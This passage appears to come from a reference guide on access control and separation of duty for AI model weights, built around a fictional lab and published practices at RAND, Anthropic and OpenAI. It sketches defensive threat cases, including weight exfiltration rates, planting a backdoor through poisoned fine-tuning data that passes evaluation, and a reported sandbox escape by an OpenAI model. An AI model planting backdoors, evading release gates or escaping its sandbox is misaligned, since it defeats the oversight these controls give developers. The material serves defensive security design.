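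Following every ancestor can exclude too many people. Each checkpoint in a long training run descends from the previous one, so if all eight Training Engineers took turns managing the run, none of them could approve its result or any later model based on it. The rule would then be stricter than SSD, because it would still apply to engineers who had left the role. A reasonable compromise would be for Fernhill to look back only to the most recent ancestor that it released after a full review. But if that review missed a backdoor, the person who inserted it could approve later versions that contain it.

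File names aren't enough to trace descent, because a renamed copy would look like a new checkpoint. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, stays the same when someone renames the file. It changes when someone alters a weight or converts the file to another format, so the system also needs a link to the parent. For each checkpoint, Fernhill should record:

- its hash;
- the hashes of all its parents;
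- the person who started the training, fine-tuning, merging or conversion.

The training software should create these records itself, since an engineer entering them by hand could leave out a parent. The store should also reject a checkpoint without parents unless it comes from a registered new run.

### Can anyone finish the release?

Each rule may be sensible on its own and still leave nobody who can perform the next step. The workflow satisfiability problem asks whether any assignment of people to steps can complete a task without breaking a rule, as dos Santos and Ranise (2017), in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, define it. Suppose Fernhill requires different people to write, evaluate and approve a checkpoint, and has these people available:

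- Write: Priya or Omar.
- Evaluate: Priya or Lena.
- Approve: Omar or Lena.

Two of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible assignments work. Priya can write, Lena evaluate and Omar approve, or Omar can write, Priya evaluate and Lena approve. If Omar writes the checkpoint and Lena evaluates it, neither breaks a rule, but nobody is left to approve it. The system can avoid this by checking before each step whether the task could still be finished afterwards. It would then reject Lena's evaluation and wait for Priya's. Crampton and Gutin (2013), in *Constraint Expressions and Workflow Satisfiability*, say that algorithms for this problem are useful for checking a workflow's design and for monitoring it while people work.

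Neither assignment works if Lena goes on leave. Dos Santos and Ranise call the ability to finish the work when people are absent "resiliency", and Fernhill should test for it before adopting a rule.

*Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (Karapetyan and Gutin, 2021) reports that the general problem is NP-hard even if the only rules require different people for certain pairs of steps. If any of 300 employees could perform any of four steps, there would be 300⁴, or 8.1 billion, possible assignments. But most rules concern only which steps have the same person, whoever that person is. The program can therefore go through the ways to group the steps by person, and use a fast matching algorithm to look for suitable people for each grouping. Four steps have only 15 groupings and six have 203, so Fernhill's release is easy to check.

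### Choosing between the three rules

The table compares the rules for a Training Engineer who might also evaluate or approve models:

| | Static (SSD) | Dynamic (DSD) | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Holding roles for two separated steps | Using both roles at once, including by a faulty program | Evaluating or approving one's own checkpoint |
| What it allows | Approving one's own checkpoint after changing teams | Doing every step alone, one role at a time | Approving each other's checkpoints as a favor |
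| Main cost | Qualified people can't help with other teams' models | People must switch roles during the day | Fernhill must build the check, and some releases may get stuck |
| What the system must record | Who holds each role | Which roles are active in each session | Who did each step on each checkpoint, and its ancestors |

Static and history-based rules can enforce the same policy. Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2005) point out in *Beyond Separation of Duty* that a company that requires three different people for a task can enforce this through the permissions it assigns or through a record of who did what.

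Simon and Zurko considered static separation too rigid to be practical, because people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles. That is a good argument for letting engineers review each other's models. But SSD needs only an accurate list of role members, while the history-based rule fails if engineers can edit the history to remove evidence that they wrote a checkpoint. Fernhill should start with SSD and switch to the history-based rule only when its training software reliably records each checkpoint's authors and ancestors and no engineer can change those records.

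DSD becomes useful after that switch, because some people will then hold both roles. As long as SSD keeps two roles apart, a DSD constraint on the same pair adds nothing. Fernhill can buy a conforming product with both kinds of constraint, but the standard has no history-based constraints, so Fernhill would have to add that check to its release software.

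## Which roles should research, infrastructure and security teams hold?

The NIST model doesn't specify what each role should permit. Fernhill has to decide that before SSD, DSD or a history-based rule can protect anything, and there is no official answer to copy yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt its general catalog of security controls to AI, which a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to call "super intelligence". Controls for AI developers are one of the five proposed use cases, but in October 2026 the project's page had an outline only for predictive AI. The design below is therefore this reference's own, though it borrows from published guidance.

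The research team holds the Researcher, Training Engineer and Evaluator roles. The infrastructure team holds Infrastructure Operator. The security team holds Security Administrator and Auditor, but no one person holds both. Release Approvers should come from outside the teams that train and deploy models, because people who have spent months on a model usually want to see it launched.

### Twelve operations and seven roles

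The table shows what each role permits. The cluster is the group of machines that stores checkpoints and trains models. The entries mean:

- Yes: the person can do it alone.
- Job: the person can start a reviewed program that does it inside the cluster, but never receives the file.
- Ask and Approve: the operation takes one person from every role marked in that row.

| Operation | Researcher | Training Engineer | Evaluator | Release Approver | Infrastructure Operator | Security Administrator | Auditor |
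|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a model through a service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Read raw weights | – | Ask | – | Approve | – | – | – |
| Write a checkpoint | – | Job | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fine-tune | Job (experiments only) | Job | – | – | – | – | – |
| Copy outside the cluster | – | – | – | Approve | Ask | Approve | – |
| Delete a checkpoint | – | Ask | – | – | Approve | – | – |
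| Record an evaluation | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Approve a release | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Deploy | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Assign roles | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Read logs | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Alter logs | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

### Who needs the files themselves?

Researchers still use the internal service instead of the files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that most uses of weights don't require flexible read access. It describes five security levels. At the third, which should stop most insiders and criminal groups, even authorized users can't read the weights directly and must work through software that makes copying difficult.

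Such software can also support fine-tuning, for which RAND suggests an interface with two functions. One runs an input through the model and returns the result from its final layer. The other takes the error signals for that layer and returns the signals for the input. At Fernhill, Researchers' fine-tuned models go into a separate experiments store, and the public servers accept nothing from it. If an experiment works, a Training Engineer repeats it from the recorded settings, and the history lists both people as authors.

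Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, are the hardest to fit into this arrangement. RAND notes that many popular tools for debugging and interpretability give full access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft aimed at stopping the most capable states, would run this research inside isolated "weight enclaves" that accept only tested and signed code, and would prohibit interactive coding there. That would severely hinder work that consists largely of trying things out, so Fernhill could let these researchers explore freely on small models. For the valuable checkpoints, they would submit reviewed code to the internal service and get measurements back.

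Measurements can also leak weights a little at a time. RAND suggests limiting total output to, for example, less than 1% of the weights' size per year, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. Its example of 400 KB an hour comes to about 3.5 GB a year. But it also suggests that each researcher could have 1 GB a month, with up to 50 accounts, which adds up to 600 GB a year. If the 1 TB file stores 16 bits per weight, a thief could reduce it to 4 bits per weight, or 250 GB, and still have a fairly good model. Fifty colluding researchers could get that out in five months. Fernhill should use the limit on total output.

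Training Engineers lose the direct read access they had in the earlier examples. Their training jobs read checkpoints constantly, but the engineers rarely need to open the files themselves. When one does, perhaps to examine a corrupted checkpoint, a Release Approver has to agree, and the engineer opens the file on a machine without a network connection. Release Approvers suit this task because they already decide what may leave the company and have no tools for using the weights. Thiergart and colleagues similarly require at least one specially vetted "custodian" to take part in authorizing any operation on weights.

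RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on model weights under output limits, 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 copy them. The caps are the same for companies of any size, and 100 people would be a third of Fernhill's staff. Some of RAND's experts thought weights couldn't be secure unless access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. With eight Training Engineers, Fernhill can stay well below every cap.

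### Infrastructure and security staff

Administrators of a storage machine can usually read everything on it, whatever permissions the role table gives them. Fernhill therefore encrypts its checkpoints and keeps the keys in a separate system, which releases them only to approved jobs. Infrastructure Operators can move checkpoint files and restore backups without being able to read them. The security team runs the key system but has no access to the files, so it can't read them either.

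Deleting checkpoints also involves the infrastructure team. Old checkpoints take up expensive storage, but a clean one may be the only way to recover from sabotage. A Training Engineer knows which checkpoints the project still needs, so the engineer requests the deletion and an operator confirms it.

The Security Administrator can't open a checkpoint but can give others permission to. *Model Gateway* (2025) goes further, describing a drug-discovery platform where a superuser has full access to every model and each model's owner decides who else may read it. This is convenient for a small research group, but at Fernhill it would let one stolen account expose every checkpoint and bring back the discretionary sharing that RBAC was meant to replace.

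Security staff also shouldn't control the evidence of what they did. Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, which reproduces a NIST control, states that people who administer access control shouldn't also administer audit functions. Fernhill gives the Auditor role to its investigators but not to its administrators. Nobody can alter the logs, because even an honest correction would make the rest of the record less reliable. RAND recommends log storage that accepts new entries but no edits starting at its second level, and hardware protection for the logs at its fourth.

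### The constraints

Fernhill uses two SSD constraints:

- ({Training Engineer, Release Approver, Infrastructure Operator, Security Administrator, Auditor}, 2)
- ({Evaluator, Release Approver, Security Administrator, Auditor}, 2)

An Evaluator may therefore also be a Training Engineer or an Infrastructure Operator, and anyone may be a Researcher. No other combinations are possible. The first constraint ensures that different people make and approve each request in the table, so reading raw weights takes two people and copying them outside takes three. It includes Infrastructure Operator, which the simpler release example left unrestricted, because that role is now involved in copying and deletion.

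One DSD constraint, ({Training Engineer, Infrastructure Operator, Evaluator}, 2), covers the combinations that SSD allows, mainly to limit what a tampered script can do.

The history-based rules apply to each checkpoint and each request:

- Nobody may evaluate or approve a checkpoint if they wrote it or any ancestor since the last fully reviewed release.
- Nobody may approve a release if they recorded its evaluation.
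- Nobody may approve a request they made.

SSD already enforces much of this, except when people change roles between steps. A release takes at least three people, since the Evaluator may also deploy. Fernhill should add Evaluator to the first SSD constraint until its training software reliably records authors and ancestors, which raises the minimum to four people.

### One checkpoint from training to deployment

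Suppose Priya is a Training Engineer and an Evaluator, Lena is an Evaluator, Omar is a Release Approver and Dana is an Infrastructure Operator. The Security Administrator has already assigned their roles. Checkpoint 60 goes through these steps:

1. Priya activates Training Engineer and submits a training job. A second Training Engineer reviews any new code, and the system signs it.
2. The job writes checkpoint 60 as a new file. The training software records its hash, its parents and Priya's name.
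3. Priya and several Researchers try the model through the internal service. They keep their results in the project's notes.
4. Lena activates Evaluator, runs the official safety tests through the service and records the results with the checkpoint's hash. The system first confirms that she isn't one of its authors.
5. Omar reads the results as Release Approver and signs the same hash.
6. Dana starts the deployment as Infrastructure Operator. The public servers load the weights only if the file, the test results and the signature all have the same hash.
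7. An Auditor compares the log with the approved steps.
8. A month later, Priya asks to delete the earlier checkpoints from the run, and Dana confirms.

*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) divides similar work among a proposer, an operator, an independent evaluator and a release owner, and enforces the division with identity and storage permissions. The evaluator owns the test data, and the proposer sees only a separate set of development examples. Fernhill should copy this, because an engineer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass them. But Priya is also an Evaluator, so she could read the tests and later train on them without breaking any constraint above. The project roles described below prevent this.

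Steps 5 and 6 also need a boundary between training and deployment. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026), a review of practitioners' advice, recommends separate accounts for development, testing and production, and a model registry (a catalog of model versions) between the training and deployment systems. It also recommends deploying the whole training pipeline instead of only the finished model. That may suit a small sales-forecasting model that retrains every night, but at Fernhill it would put training code on the public servers and make it easier for a new model to bypass Lena and Omar.

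### Testing the design against theft

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites US Department of Justice charges against a man in California accused of stealing AI trade secrets from his employer, Google. Suppose a Training Engineer at Fernhill wants to sell checkpoint 60 to a competitor. The engineer needs Omar's approval to read the file, and the machine has no network connection. The engineer could hide weights in a job's output, but a colleague reviews the code, and copying out the 250 GB version at 10 GB a year would take 25 years.

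The design is weaker against people who run the machines, because a job has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an operator with full control of a training machine could copy them from its memory. RAND proposes confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even from the machine's administrators. RAND considered the technology immature for AI chips in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial products two years later.

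A Security Administrator could also create accounts for two fake employees, make one an Infrastructure Operator and the other a Release Approver, and use all three accounts to approve a copy. SSD checks each account separately, so it would not detect that one person controls all three. Fernhill needs a second person to confirm new accounts and role assignments.

The table also covers only weights, so an engineer can still leave with source code or knowledge of how the company trains its models. Even leading developers have acknowledged that their defenses are insufficient against insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

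### Sabotage and unevaluated release

The TrojAI report also mentions a Chinese news story, reported by Reuters, about an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. If a Training Engineer at Fernhill tried this, a reviewer might notice the change. The engineer couldn't remove the log entries, overwrite an earlier checkpoint or delete one without a second person. If the damage made the model noticeably worse, Lena's tests would probably reveal it, and Fernhill could return to a clean checkpoint.

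A backdoor is harder to catch. The engineer could plant one by adding a few hundred poisoned examples to a million ordinary ones. The engineer has permission to fine-tune, Lena doesn't know the phrase that triggers the backdoor, and Omar signs an honest report of the tests. Every step follows the rules, but the backdoor still reaches customers. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior staff also attract less attention than executives. Roles help mainly after someone discovers the backdoor, because the history shows which other checkpoints to distrust.

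The design protects better against an unevaluated release. Suppose a launch is a week late and Dana's manager tells her to deploy checkpoint 61 before Lena has finished evaluating it. The servers won't load it because it has no test result. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research, describes such a gate as "fail-closed". The gate must also block the model when the results database is down. Dana mustn't be able to switch the gate off, so any change to its code or settings should need approval from someone outside the infrastructure team.

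Under pressure, Lena might satisfy the gate by running three easy tests and recording a pass. The gate should therefore require a named set of tests, which Evaluators maintain and Release Approvers agree to in advance, though Omar could still give in to the same manager.

The gate also protects only the public servers. At step 3, Researchers use checkpoint 60 before anyone has officially tested it. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in July 2026 was also still in internal use. Fernhill could require a short test before a model enters the internal service, and a longer one if the model can run code or reach the internet. The same review of research describes similar gates, which are stricter when the risk is higher.

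Taking a model off the servers should be easier than putting it on. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) found that public documents from AI developers named someone with authority to expand a deployment but nobody with authority to reduce it. At Fernhill, any Infrastructure Operator may withdraw a model on their own and explain afterwards.

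### Short projects and busy afternoons

RBAC works best when roles change less often than the people in them. Research projects are a poor fit because they start and end so often. If Fernhill has twelve projects at a time, each lasting two months with six people, 72 projects end every year. The Security Administrator has to make 72 × 6 = 432 assignments and remember as many removals. Fernhill should give project assignments an end date, so that access expires even if the administrator forgets to remove it. Engineers who still need access can request a renewal.

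Researchers also move between training and testing throughout the day. Priya may change a setting, train for an hour, test the result and change the setting again. If each test required the Evaluator role, she would switch roles a dozen times a day and soon ask for an exception. Most of these tests only help her decide what to try next, so she can run them through the service as a Training Engineer and keep the results in her notes. She needs the Evaluator role only for results that count toward a release, and this distinction holds only as long as Omar refuses to accept her notes as evidence.

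### Jobs that run under shared accounts

A training job can continue for weeks after the engineer has logged out, so it needs an account that doesn't depend on an open session. Using one service account (an account that belongs to a program) for every job is easy, but that account would need every permission that any job might need. If Fernhill's "training-service" account could read and write in all five stores, any of the eight engineers could write a program that runs under it and opens any checkpoint without asking, even where the table lists their access as "Ask".

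*AI Sandbox* (2026), a plan for a computing environment that several organizations would share, gives service accounts minimal permissions and uses short-lived credentials that work only for a stated purpose. Fernhill can do the same by calculating the permissions of each job when it starts:

job_permissions = role_permissions ∩ account_permissions ∩ requested_permissions

The first term is what Priya's active role lets a job do, the second is what the service account may do, and the third is what she listed when she submitted the job. If the job continues training from checkpoint 59, it gets two permissions, to read checkpoint 59 and to add new files to store 3, where the shared account had ten. The credentials expire daily, and the system renews them only if Priya still has the Training Engineer role, so removing her from it also stops her jobs within a day.

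Fernhill should also treat each service account as a user and assign it roles. SSD will then reject any account that can both train and deploy, which a team could otherwise easily create when automating the whole process. No service account should be a Release Approver, because an approval is useful only if a person has thought about the release.

### From seven roles to 252

So far a Training Engineer can work on every project at Fernhill. If the company wants access to depend on the project and on how sensitive the model is, the obvious method is to create a role for each combination, such as "Training Engineer, project 4, level 2". With 7 functions, 12 projects and 3 sensitivity levels, that makes

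7 × 12 × 3 = 252 roles

Each new project adds 21 roles, and a fourth level would add 84. If each of Fernhill's 300 employees had one role, the average role would have about 1.2 members and save almost no work.

A system that bases access on ten yes-or-no facts might need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 roles, one for each combination. *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) calls this "role explosion" and proposes using roles for facts that rarely change, such as a person's position, and rules for facts that change often, such as the time of day. If four of the ten facts are stable and six change often, the system needs at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules.

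There are several ways to combine roles with rules. Fernhill should choose one where rules can only remove permissions that a role grants, so that a reviewer can read the role table to find the most that anyone could do. If rules could add permissions, the reviewer would have to check every rule to learn what Priya can open.

Sensitivity is easy to turn into a rule. Each person has a clearance from 1 to 3, each checkpoint has a level, and the system allows an operation only if the role permits it and

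clearance(u) ≥ level(c)

A model fine-tuned on confidential documents may repeat them. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) therefore proposes limiting the model's use to people allowed to read all the documents. At Fernhill, a new checkpoint takes the highest level among its parents and its training data. This rule replaces three versions of each role with one, leaving 7 × 12 = 84 roles.

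Projects are harder to handle because Priya might train models for project 4 and evaluate models for project 7. If the system recorded only her two roles and her two projects, she could do both jobs on each project. The standard's user assignments don't include a project, so a role that differs by project needs a separate version for each one. Only Researcher, Training Engineer and Evaluator need this. The other four roles can cover the whole company, so 12 projects require 3 × 12 + 4 = 40 roles.

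The constraints needn't multiply either. Fernhill can keep the general Training Engineer and Evaluator roles, without permissions or direct members, and make the project versions senior to them. The two general roles bring the total to 42. SSD counts authorized users, so the original constraints will cover everyone in the project roles. DSD doesn't account for the hierarchy, but one constraint can list all 24 project versions along with Infrastructure Operator. That constraint also limits each session to one project.

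Twelve more SSD constraints, one per project, can stop anyone from being both Training Engineer and Evaluator on the same project. Priya can then see project 7's tests but not the tests for models she trains.

### Finding the roles

Fernhill is small enough to write its table by hand. Larger companies find this difficult. *RBAC Standard Rationale*, written by the standard's drafters, reports that building roles and hierarchies was the main problem its users raised. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil say designing the roles could take many months.

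There are two general methods for defining roles. Role engineering works out which permissions each task requires, as the table above does. Role mining uses a program to look for groups in the permissions people already have. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) notes that role engineering takes a lot of human effort and generally doesn't scale well, and that many versions of the role mining problem are NP-hard.

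Role-mining programs often simplify roles by allowing small mismatches with people's existing permissions. If seven engineers have the same ten permissions and an eighth has nine of them, a single role with all ten would give the eighth an extra permission, while a role with nine would remove one from the other seven. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* defines a "security-aware" version that never adds access and an "availability-aware" version that never removes it. Fernhill should use the first for anything involving model weights and could use the second for calendars.

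Neither version checks whether the existing access was right. If 28 people can read the weights because nobody removed their old roles, a program will group those 28 people and propose a role for them. Minimizing the number of roles can also conflict with separation of duty. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) looks for the smallest possible number, but if the same three people happen to train, evaluate and approve models, the smallest set of roles puts all three permissions in one role.

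*HyDRo Hybrid Development of Roles* cites several publications that describe combining the two methods as necessary. At Fernhill, the security team could draft roles from the work people do, run a role-mining program on their current access, and investigate each difference. An unexpected permission may be left over from an engineer's old job, or the engineer may need it for work that the draft overlooked.

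The table also needs an owner. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents name controls such as access restrictions and sandboxes but don't identify who writes the policies behind them. They warn that reviewers who examine one change at a time can miss the cumulative effect. Ten reasonable additions to the Training Engineer role over a year might undo the design, so the owner should compare the whole table with the original every quarter.

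## How do AI developers restrict access to weights in practice?

No AI developer appears to have published a table like Fernhill's. Companies describe some of the controls around their model weights, but not which roles they use, what each role permits or which combinations of roles they forbid. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is one of the more detailed accounts, but it covers this subject only with the phrase "role-based access with least privilege" in a list of other measures. Outsiders have to judge developers by the controls they describe and the incidents that become public.

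### RAND's five levels

The usual benchmark for weight security is five levels that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts, including senior security staff at leading AI companies. Each level adds measures to those of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of its access measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, limits on shared accounts |
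| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, logs of sensitive actions |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central stores, access only through restrictive software, approval by more than one person |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
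| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with physical access |

The second level does not include insiders in its threat model, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer that wants protection from its own staff needs the third level, which is also the first at which RAND calls for approval by several people.

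Some developers may not have met even the second level. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common. Roles can't protect such copies. If Fernhill requires two people for every read from its store but a checkpoint from last spring is still on someone's laptop, a thief will target the laptop. RAND warns more generally that strong controls in one area don't compensate for a gap in another.

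The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the two highest. Some thought the third level's measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So the scale is more useful for checking whether a developer has neglected the basics than for judging how much safer level 5 is than level 4. RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024.

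### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues are trying to turn the fifth level into specific requirements. Their SL5 Standard, a first draft dated March 2026, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the general catalog of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalog's text and adds guidance or values to particular controls. The draft assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

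For access, the draft uses the catalog's control on dual authorization, also called two-party authorization. Each organization chooses which actions require it, with emphasis on those that involve protected weights or their keys. In its notes on the control, NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion less likely. Rotation would also help if Omar, after approving every request of Priya's for two years, stopped reading them.

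The personnel rules are stricter than anything in the NIST role model. Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels, from the lowest for ordinary corporate access to the highest for custodians, who must take part in any operation on weights. All employees complete a disclosure form modeled on the US government's, and the company also interviews those at the top two levels and their references. It rescreens employees every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only custodians may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

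These levels complement roles by setting how thoroughly Fernhill must check Omar before he can hold a role. The Security Administrator could require the custodian level for anyone who becomes a Release Approver. But Thiergart and colleagues accept that private companies can't vet people as well as a government can, and think developers may need government help to meet the threat they describe.

The draft has no entry for AC-5, the catalog's control on separation of duties. This is probably because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and the complete version will build on existing government baselines. But a lab that followed only the draft could require two people for every operation on weights and still let one person both assign the custodians and edit the logs.

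### Two-party authorization at Anthropic

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They are meant for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One of them is a form of two-party authorization, and Anthropic describes how it works:

1. An employee who needs access to model weights logs in with a physical security key.
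2. The employee gives a justification.
3. A second person authorizes the request at the time it is made.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) specifies that the second person is an employee. It also says that users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and that only approved, company-managed devices can connect to systems containing weights.

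The procedure resembles the "Ask" and "Approve" entries in Fernhill's table, but Fernhill uses SSD to keep the two roles apart, and Anthropic might not. Anthropic hasn't said publicly who may approve requests, and it redacted part of its February description of the control. It says the control adds peer review, which suggests that the approver could be a teammate.

If so, SSD would have no roles to separate, because both people could hold the same one. The system would only have to check that they are different people. This check is enough for one of the purposes Anthropic gives, making it less likely that a single compromised account exposes the weights. It protects less well against two friends on the same team, or a colleague who approves requests out of courtesy. An approver from another team is less likely to owe the requester a favor but may understand the request less well, so the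 choice isn't obvious. For a small number of very valuable files, Fernhill's arrangement seems better.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary, and hoped eventually to set them low enough that a thief would have great difficulty stealing the weights before someone noticed. It was also still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Each exception to two-party authorization lets one person act alone, so the number of exceptions matters nearly as much as the rule, but Anthropic didn't give that number.

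### What other developers have published

OpenAI described a similar arrangement in a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure. An internal service manages access by role. More than one person must approve access to storage that contains model weights, and access to sensitive resources expires unless someone renews it. Of the large developers' public descriptions, this is probably the closest to the NIST model, but it doesn't list the roles.

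The other companies' safety policies from 2025 are less specific:

- Google DeepMind recommends security levels based on RAND's for models that reach particular capabilities.
- Meta would limit access to a core research team if it judged a model's risk to be high.
- Microsoft would limit access to the weights of its most capable models mainly to core research, safety and security teams.
- xAI aims to keep a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models.

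Some of these policies may have changed since. The Meta and Microsoft statements concern who may have access, and someone inside each company could check them against a membership list. xAI's statement is a goal, and an outsider could learn only after a theft that the company had missed it.

### Which insiders does the commitment cover?

Anthropic promised in its ASL-3 policy to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and some of its own employees. In May 2025 it distinguished basic insiders, who have neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights, from sophisticated insiders, who have persistent access or can request time-limited access. The commitment covers basic insiders but not sophisticated ones.

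Whether an insider is "sophisticated" or "basic" depends entirely on access, although the labels suggest a difference in skill. A new graduate who can file a request for the weights is a sophisticated insider, even if a basic insider in the finance department is a gifted hacker. At Fernhill, the eight Training Engineers and the Infrastructure Operators who run the machines would be sophisticated insiders. On a broad reading, the Researchers would be too, since the internal service they use also processes weights.

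The commitment therefore mostly covers people whom a sensible set of roles already keeps away from the weights. Two-party authorization restrains people who have access, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will stop them. RAND's level 3 is more demanding because it covers insiders such as disgruntled employees and doesn't exempt those with access. ASL-3 therefore falls short of RAND's level 3 on this point, despite the matching numbers.

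Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably violating even this narrower commitment. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude in ordinary data centers. An executive at one of them could order a corporate espionage team to take the weights, and the team would have nearly unlimited physical access to the machines. Corporate espionage teams are on the policy's list of attackers to stop, and Habryka thought nobody would naturally call another company's staff "insiders".

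Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including cloud environments. Another Anthropic employee replied that they considered the scenario outside the policy's scope because the policy excludes sophisticated insiders, and that they thought it implausible that executives would give such an order. As Habryka understood it, that reading would count 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100.

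The employee then explained that they had been thinking of people with *authorized* access to weights, and didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems. This weakens the defense, because if the exclusion covers only authorized people, Anthropic has still promised to stop an espionage team that includes a data center technician who isn't authorized to access weights.

Habryka and a commenter disagreed about whether such a team would succeed. The commenter cited Amazon's Nitro hardware, which gives Amazon's staff no way to read customers' data and which an outside security firm had examined. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic's own paper on protecting models in data centers recommends measures that aren't yet standard. Nobody presented a test of the machines that run Claude, so the exchange didn't settle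 whether Anthropic had kept its promise. Habryka was more persuasive about the wording of the promise than about the likelihood of an attack, which he himself considered low.

The February 2026 report was the first under version 3 of the policy, which dropped some of the fixed lists of required controls because Anthropic had found them too rigid. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders remained, and Anthropic explained that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. The company still aims to stop corporate espionage, and the definition still refers to systems that process weights, so the ambiguity that started the argument has not been resolved.

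RBAC can't restrict people outside the developer's access system. A data center technician at Amazon, for example, has no account in Anthropic's system and therefore no role to constrain. Anthropic has to rely on contracts, encryption and hardware protection to limit such people's access.

Another commenter objected, more practically, that criminals often get in by taking over an insider's account. If an account can reach the weights, a policy that excludes its owner may not protect much against someone who steals the password.

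### Incidents at OpenAI

Outsiders got into OpenAI's code in roughly this way in 2026. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that researchers at the security startup Hacktron combined two critical vulnerabilities, starting from a bug in OpenAI's community forum, and took over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to the company's internal code repository. The researchers reached the repository in under 72 hours, proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code.

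Role rules would not have prevented the takeover, but they could have limited its consequences. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from November, cites five people familiar with the company's practices who said OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, which made the account worth stealing. Some staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

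The NIST model addresses this problem well, but only if the company divides its files first. When the whole repository is one object, a single permission to read it covers every project. With 12 repositories for 12 projects, Fernhill could give each project's role access to one of them, and a stolen account would usually expose one project instead of all 12. The drawback is that engineers could no longer look up how another team solved the same problem, and companies use a single repository largely to make that easy.

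OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights. If so, neither the shared repository nor the break-in exposed the weights. They could still have exposed research methods, which are harder to protect. In a later report, RAND points out that developers can centralize weights on secured servers, but research insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation. Output limits also do little to protect these insights, because a few pages of notes can be sent out quickly even under a limit that would make stealing a terabyte of weights take years.

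According to the same Reuters story, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure in August 2026. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, while a member of the Saudi royal family was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. The published account doesn't suggest that he took any weights.

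Separation of duty has no bearing on the recorder, because placing it required only access to the room, not permission on any computer. But if the tool used for the searches returned only documents that an engineer's own roles allowed, the engineer could not have found executives' travel plans unless OpenAI had let all its staff read them.

### Contractors at Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes contractors who accessed models outside their assigned work. Nobody took any weights. Of these incidents, this one sounds most like a failure that roles are meant to prevent, since a contractor whose role covers one project should be able to use only that project's models.

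If the contractors' accounts permitted more than their work required, narrower roles or an earlier access review would have fixed the problem, but if the contractors found a way around the access check, correct roles would have made no difference. Fernhill should test for both by listing what each contractor's account permits and then trying to open a model that isn't on the list.

At Fernhill, too, a mistake like this wouldn't expose any weights, because contractors would use models only through the internal service.

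### Legal duties on insider access

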